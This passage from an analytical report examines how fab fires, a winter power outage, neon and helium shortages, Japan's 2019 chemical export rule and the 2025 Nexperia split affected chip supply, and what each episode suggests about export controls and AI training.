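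The AKM plant that burned in 2020 made chips that convert sound to digital signals and back, and most audio interfaces used them. The company initially suggested that it could reopen the plant in about six months, according to the audio trade news site Strata-gee. Six months later nobody had begun to clear the debris, and the company later admitted that the building had structural damage. In early 2022 it was still dismantling the wreckage and hadn't decided whether to rebuild. Evertiq's *AKM is still puzzled by the fire from 2020* reports that it had moved the staff to other jobs.

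The company first shipped the stock it had stored at the plant. It also asked rival chipmakers to supply its customers, according to Evertiq's *AKM is looking to solve supply issues following the fire* (2021), knowing it would lose some business to them. One customer, the Japanese electronics company JVCKenwood, expected shortages of some radio products from April 2021, more than five months after the fire, according to its *Important Product Information Extensive Damage to Facility of Global Microcircuit Supplier*.

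Other firms' fabs then took over production. By January 2021 Renesas was making some of the chips on spare capacity at Naka, according to SemiMedia's *Nikkei* (2021). This work continued when Naka caught fire two months later, because it was on a different line. Most audio chips took much longer to return. Strata-gee reported in February 2022 that they would start shipping in the third quarter, nearly two years after the first fire.

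Repair forecasts deserve very little weight until someone has properly inspected the damage. Renesas and Asahi Kasei both forecast a quick repair, but Renesas was nearly right and Asahi Kasei was completely wrong. The main difference was that Renesas's building was intact and the company could inspect it within two days, whereas Asahi Kasei made its forecast before it understood the damage.

### The Texas freeze

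In mid-February 2021 a winter storm cut power to Samsung, NXP and Infineon fabs in Austin, Texas. As with the power cuts in Taiwan and at Toshiba, the machines mostly survived, but output took much longer to recover than the power supply did.

Infineon had its utilities back within a week but didn't expect full output until June, four months after the shutdown (Infineon 2021). NXP lost about a month of production at two fabs, SemiMedia reported. Samsung's fab needed over a month to return to full capacity. The outage affected some 71,000 wafers and cost the company $270–360 million, according to Data Center Dynamics.

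Early estimates of the effect on world supply were too low. In *Qualcomm, Tesla, Renesas hit by Samsung’s Texan winter*, Clarke put the loss at 1–2% of February's output of chips on large wafers, assuming that Samsung would be down for a week and had safely set aside its unfinished wafers. Samsung's fab accounted for nearly 5% of such chips, so losing it for a full month would have reduced a year's supply by about 0.4%, which is small for the world but not for a customer with five days of stock.

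### How buyers coped

A buyer who can't get a chip can sometimes redesign the product to use another. Apogee had to redesign five products after the Asahi Kasei fire, which delayed production by three to eight months. It needed new circuit boards, parts and tooling, and it rewrote its software so that customers wouldn't notice any difference. Its engineers spent five months getting the old products back on sale and couldn't work on new ones in the meantime. Counts of lost output don't include the resulting delay to new products.

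A single missing part could stop a product from shipping. Dan Parks, whose company designs chips for synthesisers, told Stokes that a synthesiser has around 400 parts and "you need 400 out of 400 in order to ship that box". This is the Leontief case from the Tohoku studies, and it explains why some finished designs were held up by a single processor. Noise Engineering, a small synthesiser company in that position, started selling software versions of its instruments, which need no new chips.

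Carmakers adapted mostly by choosing which cars to build. According to S&P Global Mobility, they used their chips in the most profitable models and trim levels, cut discounts and raised prices, and some made higher profits on fewer cars. This kind of rationing makes the total loss smaller than in Elliott and Jackson's worst case, though car buyers bore much of the loss.

Large buyers also tried to secure future supply. Ford announced a partnership with the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, and General Motors made similar arrangements with seven chip producers. Small buyers had less to offer. Apogee said the chipmaker Microchip wanted non-cancellable orders more than a year ahead but didn't guarantee delivery. Such commitments at least give a chipmaker some reason to expand, which is why Dow wanted one from Sumitomo in 1993.

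### Why old chips stayed short

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process with a size in nanometres, and a larger number generally means an older process. The most advanced fabs were making 5-nanometre chips by 2020. The worst shortages in the Commerce Department's survey were of chips made on processes from 40 to 800 nanometres, including microcontrollers, sensors and the analog chips that manage power.

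Many of these chips sell for very little, which discourages companies from building new fabs to make them. The owner of an old fab has usually paid off the machines and can sell chips cheaply, while a new fab would have to recover its costs at the same prices, so most investment goes into advanced processes. Companies were already struggling to buy equipment for making older chips before 2020, and carmakers kept needing more of these chips after phone and PC sales had cooled. Switching to newer chips helps only in some cases. S&P Global Mobility notes that a powerful central computer can replace several of a car's control units, but that analog and power chips gain little or nothing from advanced processes.

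Chipmakers responded to the shortage by investing more. The Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that they would invest nearly $150 billion in 2021, up from a previous annual record of no more than $115 billion. But a new fab takes about three years and $10 billion to build, according to Stokes, so little of that money could relieve the shortage quickly.

Even reusing an old building takes years. In May 2022 Renesas (2022) announced that it would spend ¥90 billion to turn its closed Kofu factory into a fab for power chips. It reopened the site in April 2024, but a year later the fab still wasn't in mass production. Digitimes reported that only three of the seven fabs completed in Japan in the two years to March 2025 had begun mass production by April 2025. Market conditions also delayed production. The memory maker Kioxia finished a fab in July 2024 and then waited for the market to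 improve.

### How the shortage ended

Average lead times peaked in May 2022 and then fell. Christopher Rolland, the Susquehanna analyst who tracked them, attributed the fall mostly to lower demand and less to higher supply, according to fDi Intelligence. Nobody seems to have measured how much each contributed, but the timing supports him, because fabs were already running above 90% of capacity and a plant approved in early 2021 would usually not have opened until 2024. Some of the lost demand may have been excess orders, which buyers could simply stop placing.

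The shortage lasted longer for carmakers than for most other chip buyers. By July 2023 S&P Global Mobility estimated that chip supplies could support 22 million vehicles a quarter, about the 2019 production rate. It still considered several types of chip scarce, but carmakers could plan around those shortages.

Forecasts of the shortage's length were roughly right. Hamling, Bucaille and Crossan of Deloitte expected it to last about 24 months, with many chips scarce throughout 2022 and some delays running into 2023. In the spring of 2021 Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, warned that it might last into 2022 and possibly 2023, Verdict reported. But Deloitte expected supply to catch up with rising demand, and the shortage ended partly because demand stopped growing. If demand had kept growing, as demand for AI chips has since, the shortage could have lasted until the new fabs opened.

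### Did it slow AI training?

Indirect evidence suggests that the shortage had at most a small effect on AI training. Developers trained AI on chips made with much newer processes than the chips in shortest supply. Nvidia's A100, the leading training chip of the time, used a 7-nanometre process. In mid-2021, when average chip lead times had reached a record, Tom's Hardware noted that processors were in decent supply and that resellers' prices for graphics cards, which are similar to AI chips, were falling.

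AI developers weren't fully protected, though. Servers also need cheap power-management chips, which were scarce. Gelsinger listed substrates, the small boards that carry advanced processors, among the shortages that could take a couple of years to fix. Some servers may well have arrived late. But a supplier short of a cheap part has good reason to use it in its most expensive products first, as carmakers did, and an AI server is worth far more than most things that use the same power chips.

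## Lost gas supplies: neon in 2022 and helium in 2026

The fires and the freeze of 2020–21 each removed at most a few percent of the world's chips, yet they helped stop car factories. Two wars have since cut off much larger shares of gases that fabs need, but no fab appears to have reduced its output in either case. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shut plants that made about half of chipmakers' neon, and the US-Israeli war with Iran has cut off roughly 30% of the world's helium since March 2026.

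People chose to start both wars, but nobody was aiming at chipmakers, so the gas losses were as unintended as those from a fire. Wars tend to give more warning than fires, though, and neon buyers had already been through a smaller version of the same crisis a few years earlier.

### What the two gases do

The lasers that print patterns on most chips use neon. Their light comes from small amounts of argon or krypton mixed with fluorine, and the other 96–98% of the gas is neon, which aids the reaction without reacting with the fluorine. By-products build up as the laser runs, so it regularly needs fresh gas. The laser maker Cymer looked at using helium instead, but helium made the lasers much less efficient, according to Cacouris and Rausa's *How One Light Source Manufacturer Overcame The 2015 Neon Crisis*.

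Fabs use helium to cool wafers during etching, to carry other gases and to find leaks, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *The AI economy runs on helium*. Other unreactive gases remove heat less efficiently or cost far more, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

Neither gas therefore has a good substitute inside the fab. But it's much easier to start producing neon in a new place than helium. Neon makes up 0.0018% of the air, and the biggest plants that extract oxygen from air for steel mills can also capture neon, so a country with a large steel industry can make its own. Helium builds up underground over millions of years, and companies collect it as a by-product of natural gas. They can't produce much more of it without the right gas fields, and when a gas plant shuts down, it stops producing helium too.

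Neon is also easier to recycle than helium, because used laser gas is still more than 95% neon. Some of a fab's helium, such as the gas for leak detection, is almost impossible to recover.

### The first neon scare

*Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors* (DeCarlo and Goodman, 2022) reports that Ukraine supplied about 70% of chipmakers' neon in 2014, largely because of the old Soviet steel industry. Russia's occupation of Crimea that year delayed shipments. Fukuda, of the laser maker Gigaphoton, also blames the shortage on the closure or replacement of old oxygen plants in Eastern Europe, many of which had released their neon because nobody would buy it. By 2015 the world was making about 400 million litres a year, 75 million (16%) less than buyers wanted.

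Reports of the resulting price rise range from sixfold to twentyfold. Customs data collected by DeCarlo and Goodman show a much smaller rise in Ukraine's average export price for neon and similar gases, from $51 per cubic metre in 2014 to $174 in 2015, before it fell to $98 in 2016. As with memory chips in 1993, the most often quoted prices were probably those that buyers in a hurry paid.

Gas suppliers in Japan forecast that they would run out of neon by the end of August 2015, which could have stopped nearly all chipmaking there. That didn't happen, partly because chipmakers learned to use less. Cymer had about 2,500 lasers in more than 150 fabs, and within weeks it gave their owners temporary settings that cut neon use by about 30%. It then wrote control software that halved consumption. Chipmakers normally test such a change on a few machines for six to nine months. This time Cymer tested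 it on more than 40 machines in a dozen fabs and released it in early September, four months after the shortage began. Cymer expected its measures to eventually save over 70 million litres a year, nearly as much as the whole shortfall.

Gigaphoton offered similar software and reduced the time needed to qualify a new gas supplier from 6–12 months to as little as one month. Both companies were advertising their own products, so their accounts may be flattering. Still, it makes sense that chipmakers would qualify suppliers faster when the alternative was a stopped fab. Ordinary qualification times are probably too long for forecasting how buyers will respond to an emergency.

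The scare led some chipmakers to find other suppliers or build up stocks. Chinese producers added a lot of capacity, and by 2022 Ukraine's share of world supply had fallen to about 50%. US chipmakers prepared less well and still got nearly all their imported chip-grade neon from Ukraine. Interest in recycling seems to have faded once neon was cheap again. Cymer wrote in 2015 that several factories planned to reclaim their used gas, but in April 2024 the South Korean news site KED Global reported that chipmakers were still releasing it into the air.

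### Neon in 2022

Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odessa, made 45–54% of the world's chip-grade neon, according to Alper's *Russia's attack on Ukraine halts half of world's neon output for chips* (2022). Cryoin stopped work on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded, and both companies had closed by 11 March. Russia, another large producer, restricted its own exports in mid-2022, according to SPIE, a professional society for optics.

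Neon prices were climbing well before the invasion. Neon in China cost four times as much in late February as it had in October, partly because the government had closed steel mills to reduce pollution before the Winter Olympics. Prices then rose much further. South Korea paid an average of $1.9 million a ton from January to August, more than 32 times the 2021 average, according to the trade site Abachy.

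Chipmakers could have afforded even the Korean price. The roughly 540 tons of neon they used in 2021 would have cost about $1 billion at that price, or 0.2% of the $500 billion chip market in Elliott and Jackson's example. The danger was that there might not be enough neon to buy at any price.

Alper quoted an analyst who thought chipmakers might be unable to supply many customers if stocks ran out by April. Another source told her that starting neon production elsewhere would take nine months to two years. Lita Shon-Roy of TECHCET estimated that the largest chipmakers had at least two months' stock and many others had less. If half the supply was gone and nothing replaced it, a shared two-month stock would have lasted four months, until late June. A chipmaker that bought only Ukrainian neon would have used up the same stock by late April, so US firms should have been in the most trouble.

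There don't seem to be any reports of a fab stopping for lack of neon, then or later. Intel and the equipment maker Applied Materials expected supplies to stay tight well into 2023, so the shortage was real. But average waiting times for chips started to fall after May 2022, when a neon shortage should have lengthened them. Falling demand for chips explains much of the drop, and it must have reduced neon use too.

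It isn't clear where all the replacement neon came from, but the plants China had built since 2014 seem the most likely source. The best-documented new supply is in South Korea, which in 2019 had already lost easy access to Japanese hydrogen fluoride, a chemical used to etch and clean chips. SK hynix had worked with the steelmaker POSCO and the gas company TEMC to produce neon domestically. The partners shipped their first gas in January 2022, a month before the invasion. SK hynix began using it in April and aimed to buy only Korean neon by 2024.

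This was quick only because the project had started before the war, so it doesn't contradict the estimate of nine months to two years. Recycling probably contributed little, since Samsung didn't plan to use recycled neon until 2025. The software from 2015 had already lowered every laser's consumption, so chipmakers couldn't save that gas again.

### The loss of Qatar's helium

The gas complex at Ras Laffan in Qatar stopped operating on 2 March 2026 after Iranian attacks. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar's exports have to pass. Missile strikes on 18 March caused damage that Qatar expected to take years to repair.

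Estimates of Qatar's share of world helium range from 30% to about a third, but Asian chipmakers relied on Qatar much more heavily. Taiwan got nearly 88% of its imports of rare gases, which include helium and neon, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% in 2021, according to Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026). China and South Korea each bought more than half their helium from Qatar, according to the Qatar Financial Centre's *Helium under pressure* (2026).

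The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth told Fortune (2026) that some production within about six weeks had been the best case, but now looked highly unlikely. He was right to be doubtful. Bloomberg's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026) reported that in early November Qatar was loading liquefied natural gas at about half the pre-war rate and ships in the strait were still coming under attack. Helium production may have partly recovered along with gas, but there are no good figures.

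Saad al-Kaabi, the head of QatarEnergy, said on 5 December that the two damaged gas units would return in mid to late 2029 (Varghese 2026, *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27*). The helium shortage probably won't last that long. Qatar estimated in March that the damage would reduce its helium exports by 14%, or about 4% of world supply. Before the war, the world produced about 8% more helium than it used, so if ships could pass through the strait safely again, the damage alone shouldn't cause a shortage.

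Spot helium prices doubled within weeks, but Kornbluth said spot trade normally makes up only about 2% of the market. Prices for regular customers rose less. *China moves to build helium reserve* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, announced an average increase of more than 30% from July.

### Has any fab cut its output?

No chipmaker is known to have done so. In May, ten weeks into the disruption, the analyst Dan Hutcheson found no measurable effect on chip sales or production. His *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* (Hutcheson, 2026) quotes GlobalFoundries as expecting to lose about half a percentage point of its profit margin each quarter. In June TSMC expected no significant impact, and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported no effect on production, according to Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium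 Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*.

Those statements are from the first four months, and companies like to reassure their investors. The later evidence is thinner but consistent with them. On 6 November Marketplace quoted Sophia Hayes, a chemistry professor at Washington University, who hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant. But one of Polar Semiconductor's three helium suppliers had put the small Minnesota chipmaker on allocation. A fab could have slowed production without telling anyone, but a large stoppage would have been hard to hide from customers.

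Some forecasts were much gloomier. The Qatar Financial Centre warned that chipmaking could face "meaningful constraints" if the disruption lasted through the end of the summer, and the disruption did last that long. In June, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called helium an overlooked bottleneck (Zafar, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*, 2026). In April, Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) had more accurately forecast no severe disruption, with risks growing if the war dragged on.

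The most accurate forecast was based on nine earlier disasters. In March, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect* (Hutcheson, 2026) predicted that the loss of helium would most likely be a "nothing burger" for chip sales. One of the nine disasters, presumably the 1993 explosion, removed half the world's capacity for a packaging material. In the year after each disaster, chip sales, prices and unit shipments were, on average, all slightly above their five-year averages.

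Hutcheson admits that the small increases could be noise. His benchmark is a centred average that includes months after each disaster, so a lasting loss would lower the benchmark too and be harder to see. Total sales also can't show whether one company lost customers to another, as Ericsson did in 2000. Still, if these disasters had often caused large worldwide losses, his data should show some sign of them.

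### Why chipmakers had enough helium

Stocks, recycling, new suppliers and the ability to outbid other users all protected chipmakers. Nobody seems to have measured how much each contributed, but rough arithmetic gives some idea.

Lichtenberg cites Moody's figures of 184 million cubic metres for world helium supply in 2025 and 170 million for demand. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of Moody's says about a quarter of all helium goes to chipmakers. The table shows what happens if the world loses 30% of its supply and chipmakers still get all the helium they want.

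| Million cubic metres a year | Before the war | Without Qatar |
|---|---|---|
| World supply | 184 | 129 |
| Chipmakers' use | 43 | 43 |
| Left for everyone else | 141 | 86 |

Other users wanted about 127 million, so they would fall about a third short. Chipmakers would lose no gas, even with no stocks, no recycling and no new production anywhere.

Chip companies could probably get this priority because helium is a tiny part of a chip's cost. Quinn-Barabanov told Petroni and Orru that these companies have "almost no sensitivity to high helium prices" and can outbid nearly all other users. By late March, Samsung and SK hynix were already putting secure supplies ahead of cost, according to TrendForce (2026). Other users seem to have borne the losses. In October, CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) reported that the shortage was affecting a range of industries.

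Outbidding other buyers would have helped chipmakers much less with neon. They use over 70% of the world's supply, so after half of it was lost, even buying all the rest would have given them only about 70% of what they needed. In 2022 they had to rely on stocks, using less neon, and new producers.

Stored helium made the loss easier on everyone. The shortfall in the table is 41 million cubic metres a year, or about 27 million from March to early November. In 2025 Linde, the largest industrial gas supplier, opened a cavern in Texas that can hold more than 85 million cubic metres. A third of that would have covered the whole gap. The amount in storage isn't public, and gas companies rationed some customers, so they may have had less than they needed or held some back. These private stores mattered more because the US government had finished selling its helium reserve in 2024.

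Chipmakers' own stocks were smaller. Samsung and SK hynix had enough helium to last until at least June. Liquid helium keeps for only about 45 days in its containers, so fabs can't easily hoard it.

Recycling helped most at TSMC, which recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses, according to Hutcheson. It needs to buy only a tenth to a fifth as much as a similar company that recycles nothing, and the same stock lasts it five to ten times as long. This may be why TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026) described the shortage as hitting South Korea harder, even though Taiwan bought a larger share of its gas from Qatar. The recycling equipment was already in place when the supply stopped, which was not the case for neon in 2022.

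New suppliers became important within a few months. By mid-July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were each buying more helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). The switch may have happened quickly partly because large gas companies already bought helium in several countries, so many chipmakers could keep the same supplier and get gas from another country. The United States and Canada together made 46% of the world's helium in 2025. But by turning to US gas, buyers have replaced one dependence with another, a risk Wang raised in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026).

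Other governments made the shortage slightly worse by restricting helium exports. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April, and China imposed a temporary export ban on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, took the ban as a sign that Beijing expected a long disruption. China imports much of its helium, so its ban probably removed little from the world market. The United States encouraged production instead. On 23 October the Energy Department listed helium as a critical material, which makes more federal financing available to producers (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). Any new plants will open too late to ease the 2026 shortage.

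Of the four buffers, a buyer facing US chip controls can most easily copy stocks and recycling, by stockpiling chips before a rule takes effect and getting more work out of each one. It can also look for new suppliers, although the controls are meant to leave it without good ones. Outbidding other customers is much harder, because chipmakers could always get helium by paying more, but an American company can't legally sell a controlled chip to a Chinese developer at any price without a licence.

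## Deliberate cut-offs of ordinary chip supplies: South Korea in 2019 and Nexperia in 2025

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a licence for each sale of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. In October 2025 China stopped exports of packaged chips from the Chinese plants of the Dutch company Nexperia. Neither case involved advanced AI chips. The products were similar to those that earlier accidents had cut off, so the main difference is that these disruptions were deliberate.

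South Korean chipmakers don't seem to have lost any output, while the first carmaker to halt a factory did so about three and a half weeks after China's ban. In both cases, buyers kept looking for other suppliers after the worst was over, which buyers seldom did after accidents.

### Japan's licensing rule

The three chemicals were hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, a film that goes into flexible screens. Japanese companies had been shipping all three to South Korea under bulk licences, which cover many sales at once. From 4 July 2019 they had to apply for a separate licence for each contract, giving details of the product and its end user, and the government could refuse. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) said it had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of these goods, which have military uses. The press mostly saw the rule as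 retaliation for South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers.

Japan announced the rule three days before it took effect, so buyers had little time to stock up. Photoresist imports jumped that month, but no good figures exist for any company's stocks.

Many people expected serious trouble. According to CGTN's *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?* (2019), Japan supplied 94% of South Korea's fluorinated polyimide, 92% of its photoresist and 44% of its hydrogen fluoride, and other sources would be very hard to find in the short term. But the rule covered only some grades of polyimide and photoresist, chiefly the photoresist for extreme-ultraviolet machines, which made up less than 1% of the photoresist trade by weight but cost more than 20 times as much per kilogram as the average.

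The table shows how far South Korea's dependence on Japan fell. The 2018 figures come from Asia Business Daily's *Dependence on SoBuJang Decreased*, the 2019 and 2022 figures from its *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*, and the 2024 figure from SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025).

| Japan's share of South Korean imports | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
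|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | About 42% | 32.2% | 7.7% | – |
| Photoresist | 93.2% | 88.3% | 77.4% | 65.4% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | About 45% | 42.9% | 33.3% | – |

The 2018 figures for hydrogen fluoride and polyimide are based on the assumption that the newspaper swapped their declines, because the figures wouldn't fit the later data otherwise. Estimates of Japan's share of polyimide before the rule range from 21% to 94%, probably because the lower estimates include many plastics unrelated to screens.

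### How South Korea replaced the acid

Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by 83.7% in a month, to 479 tons in July 2019 (The Japan Times, 2019). *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) estimates how much of the fall in trade the rule caused. It compares Japan's monthly exports of the three chemicals to South Korea with its exports of similar products and its exports to other countries, from January 2018 to May 2021. If all of these would have moved in parallel without the rule, the gap that opened after July 2019 is the rule's effect.

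For hydrogen fluoride, the gap in the natural logarithm of export value was −3.44 in the third quarter of 2019. That converts to a percentage as follows:

change = e^(−3.44) − 1 = −96.8%

To check whether the fall in exports was due to chance, the economists repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time pretending that Japan had restricted some other product or destination. The real fall was well outside the usual range of these results. Exports to South Korea were still depressed in 2021.

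As a further check, they built a comparison series from trade flows that had tracked South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride before the rule, and found the same pattern. But 38% of that series was South Korean imports of hydrogen fluoride from China, which may have risen because of the rule. If so, the check overstates the loss somewhat, but not by enough to matter, because nearly all the trade had disappeared.

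South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride hardly changed relative to other products, because buyers turned to Taiwan and the United States within months. In January 2020, six months after the rule, the government announced that the South Korean company Soulbrain could mass-produce hydrogen fluoride pure enough for chips. SK Materials began mass-producing a very pure grade in mid-2020.

The switch didn't make South Korea self-sufficient. Li, writing for a Chinese chip-industry news site, cites ministry data that put China's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports at 51% in 2019 and 75% in 2020. Some of the acid counted as South Korean may therefore be Chinese acid that local firms purified. According to SemiMedia, Japan also still dominates the supply of dry hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers need for the most advanced chips.

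### Photoresist from Belgium

Imports of photoresist from Japan barely fell, but Makioka and Zhang estimate that the value of imports from Belgium rose roughly tenfold in the third quarter of 2019. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests that buyers had switched from ordinary photoresist to the expensive restricted kind. Samsung was reportedly buying it from a joint venture between the Japanese company JSR and the Belgian research centre IMEC. A partly Japanese-owned plant was supplying what Japan had restricted, and its product appeared in trade statistics as Belgian.

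Japan also relaxed the rule fairly soon. In December 2019 METI allowed bulk licences covering three years' supply of photoresist but kept the other two materials under the stricter system (Shilov, 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*). South Korea's Dongjin Semichem began mass-producing photoresist only at the end of 2022. By 2025 South Korean firms had made progress with older types, but three Japanese companies still held 97% of the market for extreme-ultraviolet photoresist.

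The rule had no measurable effect on trade in the broad customs category that includes fluorinated polyimide. South Korean companies such as Kolon Industries began making fluorinated polyimide after the rule, but in 2023 their product still couldn't fully replace Japan's. ETNews reported that South Korea imported more photoresist and polyimide from Japan in 2020 than in 2019 because its chip industry was booming.

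Substitutes were more expensive. Jeong In-gyo, a trade professor at Inha University, told Asia Business Daily that South Korea had been paying 110 or 120 won for materials it could have bought for 100. Chipmakers could easily afford the extra cost, as they could with neon and helium.

### Did chip output fall?

South Korea's chip exports dipped in the last quarter of 2019 relative to its other exports, but probably not because of Japan's export rule. Demand for memory chips was weak at the time, and Makioka and Zhang call the result inconclusive. Japan had supplied a third or more of the hydrogen fluoride that South Korea imported. If output had fallen in proportion to the missing acid, as it did with missing parts in 2011, South Korea might have lost around a third of its chip production. A loss that large would have been obvious in the export figures.

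The same study found a much bigger effect on chipmaking machines. South Korea's imports of them from the Netherlands and Germany fell by more than 97% in the third quarter of 2019, and its exports of them to China rose about eightfold. The economists suggest that chipmakers postponed deliveries because they lacked the chemicals to run the machines, and moved some production to China. The timing fits, but companies plan fabs years ahead and can't move them in a quarter, so many of the machines were probably going to China anyway. A few very expensive machines can also change a single quarter's imports substantially, and weak memory demand gave chipmakers a good reason to delay deliveries.

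### Customers that didn't come back

Japan lifted the rule on 23 March 2023, after 44 months. METI's *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice* (2023) put all three materials back under a bulk licence, a week after the two governments announced a deal. In return, South Korea withdrew its complaint at the World Trade Organization, according to its foreign ministry's *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (2023).

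By then Japanese producers had lost most of the South Korean market for hydrogen fluoride. In 2022 they sold $8.3 million of the chipmaking grade there, 87.6% less than in 2018, which implies that annual sales fell by about $59 million. Even at the height of the chip boom, in the first eleven months of 2021, sales recovered only to $11.1 million, according to Asia Business Daily's *Due to the semiconductor boom... Japan's hydrofluoric acid imports increased again*.

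Those figures all predate the lifting of the rule, so they can't show whether the customers later returned. Photoresist is a better test because its import data run to 2024. Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell by about four percentage points a year between 2018 and 2022, while the rule was mostly in force, and by six points a year from 2022 to 2024. Buyers evidently kept diversifying after they no longer had to. Some of the lost share may have gone to Japanese-owned plants abroad, though, and because the market was growing, a smaller share didn't necessarily mean less revenue.

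Makioka and Zhang also compared company accounts, without a formal statistical test because they had so few firms:

| Group of four companies | Change in sales | Change in investment |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean chemical makers | Up 38.7% from 2016–18 to 2019–21 | Roughly tripled from 2019 to 2020 |
| Japanese firms' South Korean subsidiaries | Up 55.7% from 2016–18 to 2019–21 | Doubled in 2019 |
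| Their parent companies in Japan | Down 2.6%, 2.3% and 10.3% in successive years to 2021 | Down in 2019 and 2020 |

The parents' decline is weak evidence of damage from the rule, because two of the four, Central Glass and Zeon, also make products such as glass and synthetic rubber, and the pandemic hit in the middle of the period. The subsidiaries' growth is more informative. Japanese companies kept some South Korean customers by making the chemicals in South Korea, so Japan as a country lost more business than its companies did.

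### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, which is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors and ships more than 100 billion of them a year. Cars use large numbers of them. Before the dispute, Nexperia made wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and sent most of them to Dongguan in southern China for cutting, packaging and testing.

At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to restrict Wingtech's control of Nexperia. The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business or personnel for a year. Officials reportedly feared that Wingtech would move technology and production to China. In October, an Amsterdam court suspended Wingtech's controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, as a Nexperia director and put nearly all of Wingtech's votes under independent administration.

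China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. That was roughly 190 million chips a day. Nexperia's wafer fabs in Europe were undamaged, but its packaging plants in Malaysia and the Philippines couldn't take over that much work at once.

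*When the chips are down*, a European Council on Foreign Relations policy alert, warned during the crisis that the shortages looked likely to seriously disrupt car production and that Nexperia's survival was at stake. Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October, 24 days after the ban. The Japanese affiliates that ran short of parts in 2011 had held just over three weeks of materials, so carmakers were apparently no better protected in 2025, even though the 2020–22 chip shortage had given them good reason to hold more stock.

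China eased the ban quickly. After Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce on 30 October, the Chinese commerce ministry offered exemptions, and by 9 November it had exempted chips for civilian use. The Dutch government suspended its own order ten days later. No good count exists of the vehicle production lost in the meantime.

### One company becomes two

Lifting the ban did not restore the old supply chain. In late October Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to the Dongguan plant, so it had permission to export but was running short of chips to package. A year later the Chinese arm still couldn't get wafers from Europe, and headquarters still couldn't use the Chinese packaging plants.

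Both halves have since looked for replacements. The Chinese arm started searching for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025 and partnered with Chinese manufacturers. By July and August 2026 it had reached risk production, making early batches before all the tests were complete. Its head told Yicai Global that its three main product lines would have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of 2026. The head has an obvious interest in sounding confident, but even partial success within ten months would be fast. It probably helped that the chips are simple and Chinese fabs already existed to make the wafers.

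The rest of Nexperia is expanding its packaging plants in Malaysia and the Philippines. Its revenue was $300 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Nexperia, and $389 million in the third, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Nexperia continues growth in Q3*. Quarterly revenue had averaged about $510 million in 2025, based on the annual revenue in Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). A year after the ban, revenue was back to about three-quarters of that average. Part of the remaining gap is sales that the Chinese arm now keeps.

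Industry insiders told Yicai that some other makers of power chips had probably taken market share from Nexperia's Chinese arm after the split. China's ban also gave some customers a reason to avoid China altogether. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said the Dutch side had benefited from customers who wanted a supply chain independent of China (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026).

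Tilger still thinks the two halves of Nexperia could reunite, but the legal dispute is escalating. Wingtech is suing Nexperia in China for about $1.2 billion, and Nexperia is suing Wingtech in the Netherlands for $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no force in China. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reported that court-appointed officials are looking for investors who might buy a stake in Nexperia.

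### What intent changed

The loss of supply depended on how officials applied the rules. Japan put all three chemicals under the same licensing system, but exports of hydrogen fluoride almost stopped while exports of the other two continued. One reason is that hydrogen fluoride can be used to make chemical weapons, so officials checked it more strictly. An engineer can estimate the output lost to a fire by inspecting the damage, but nobody outside the government can estimate the loss from a licensing rule until trade figures come out.

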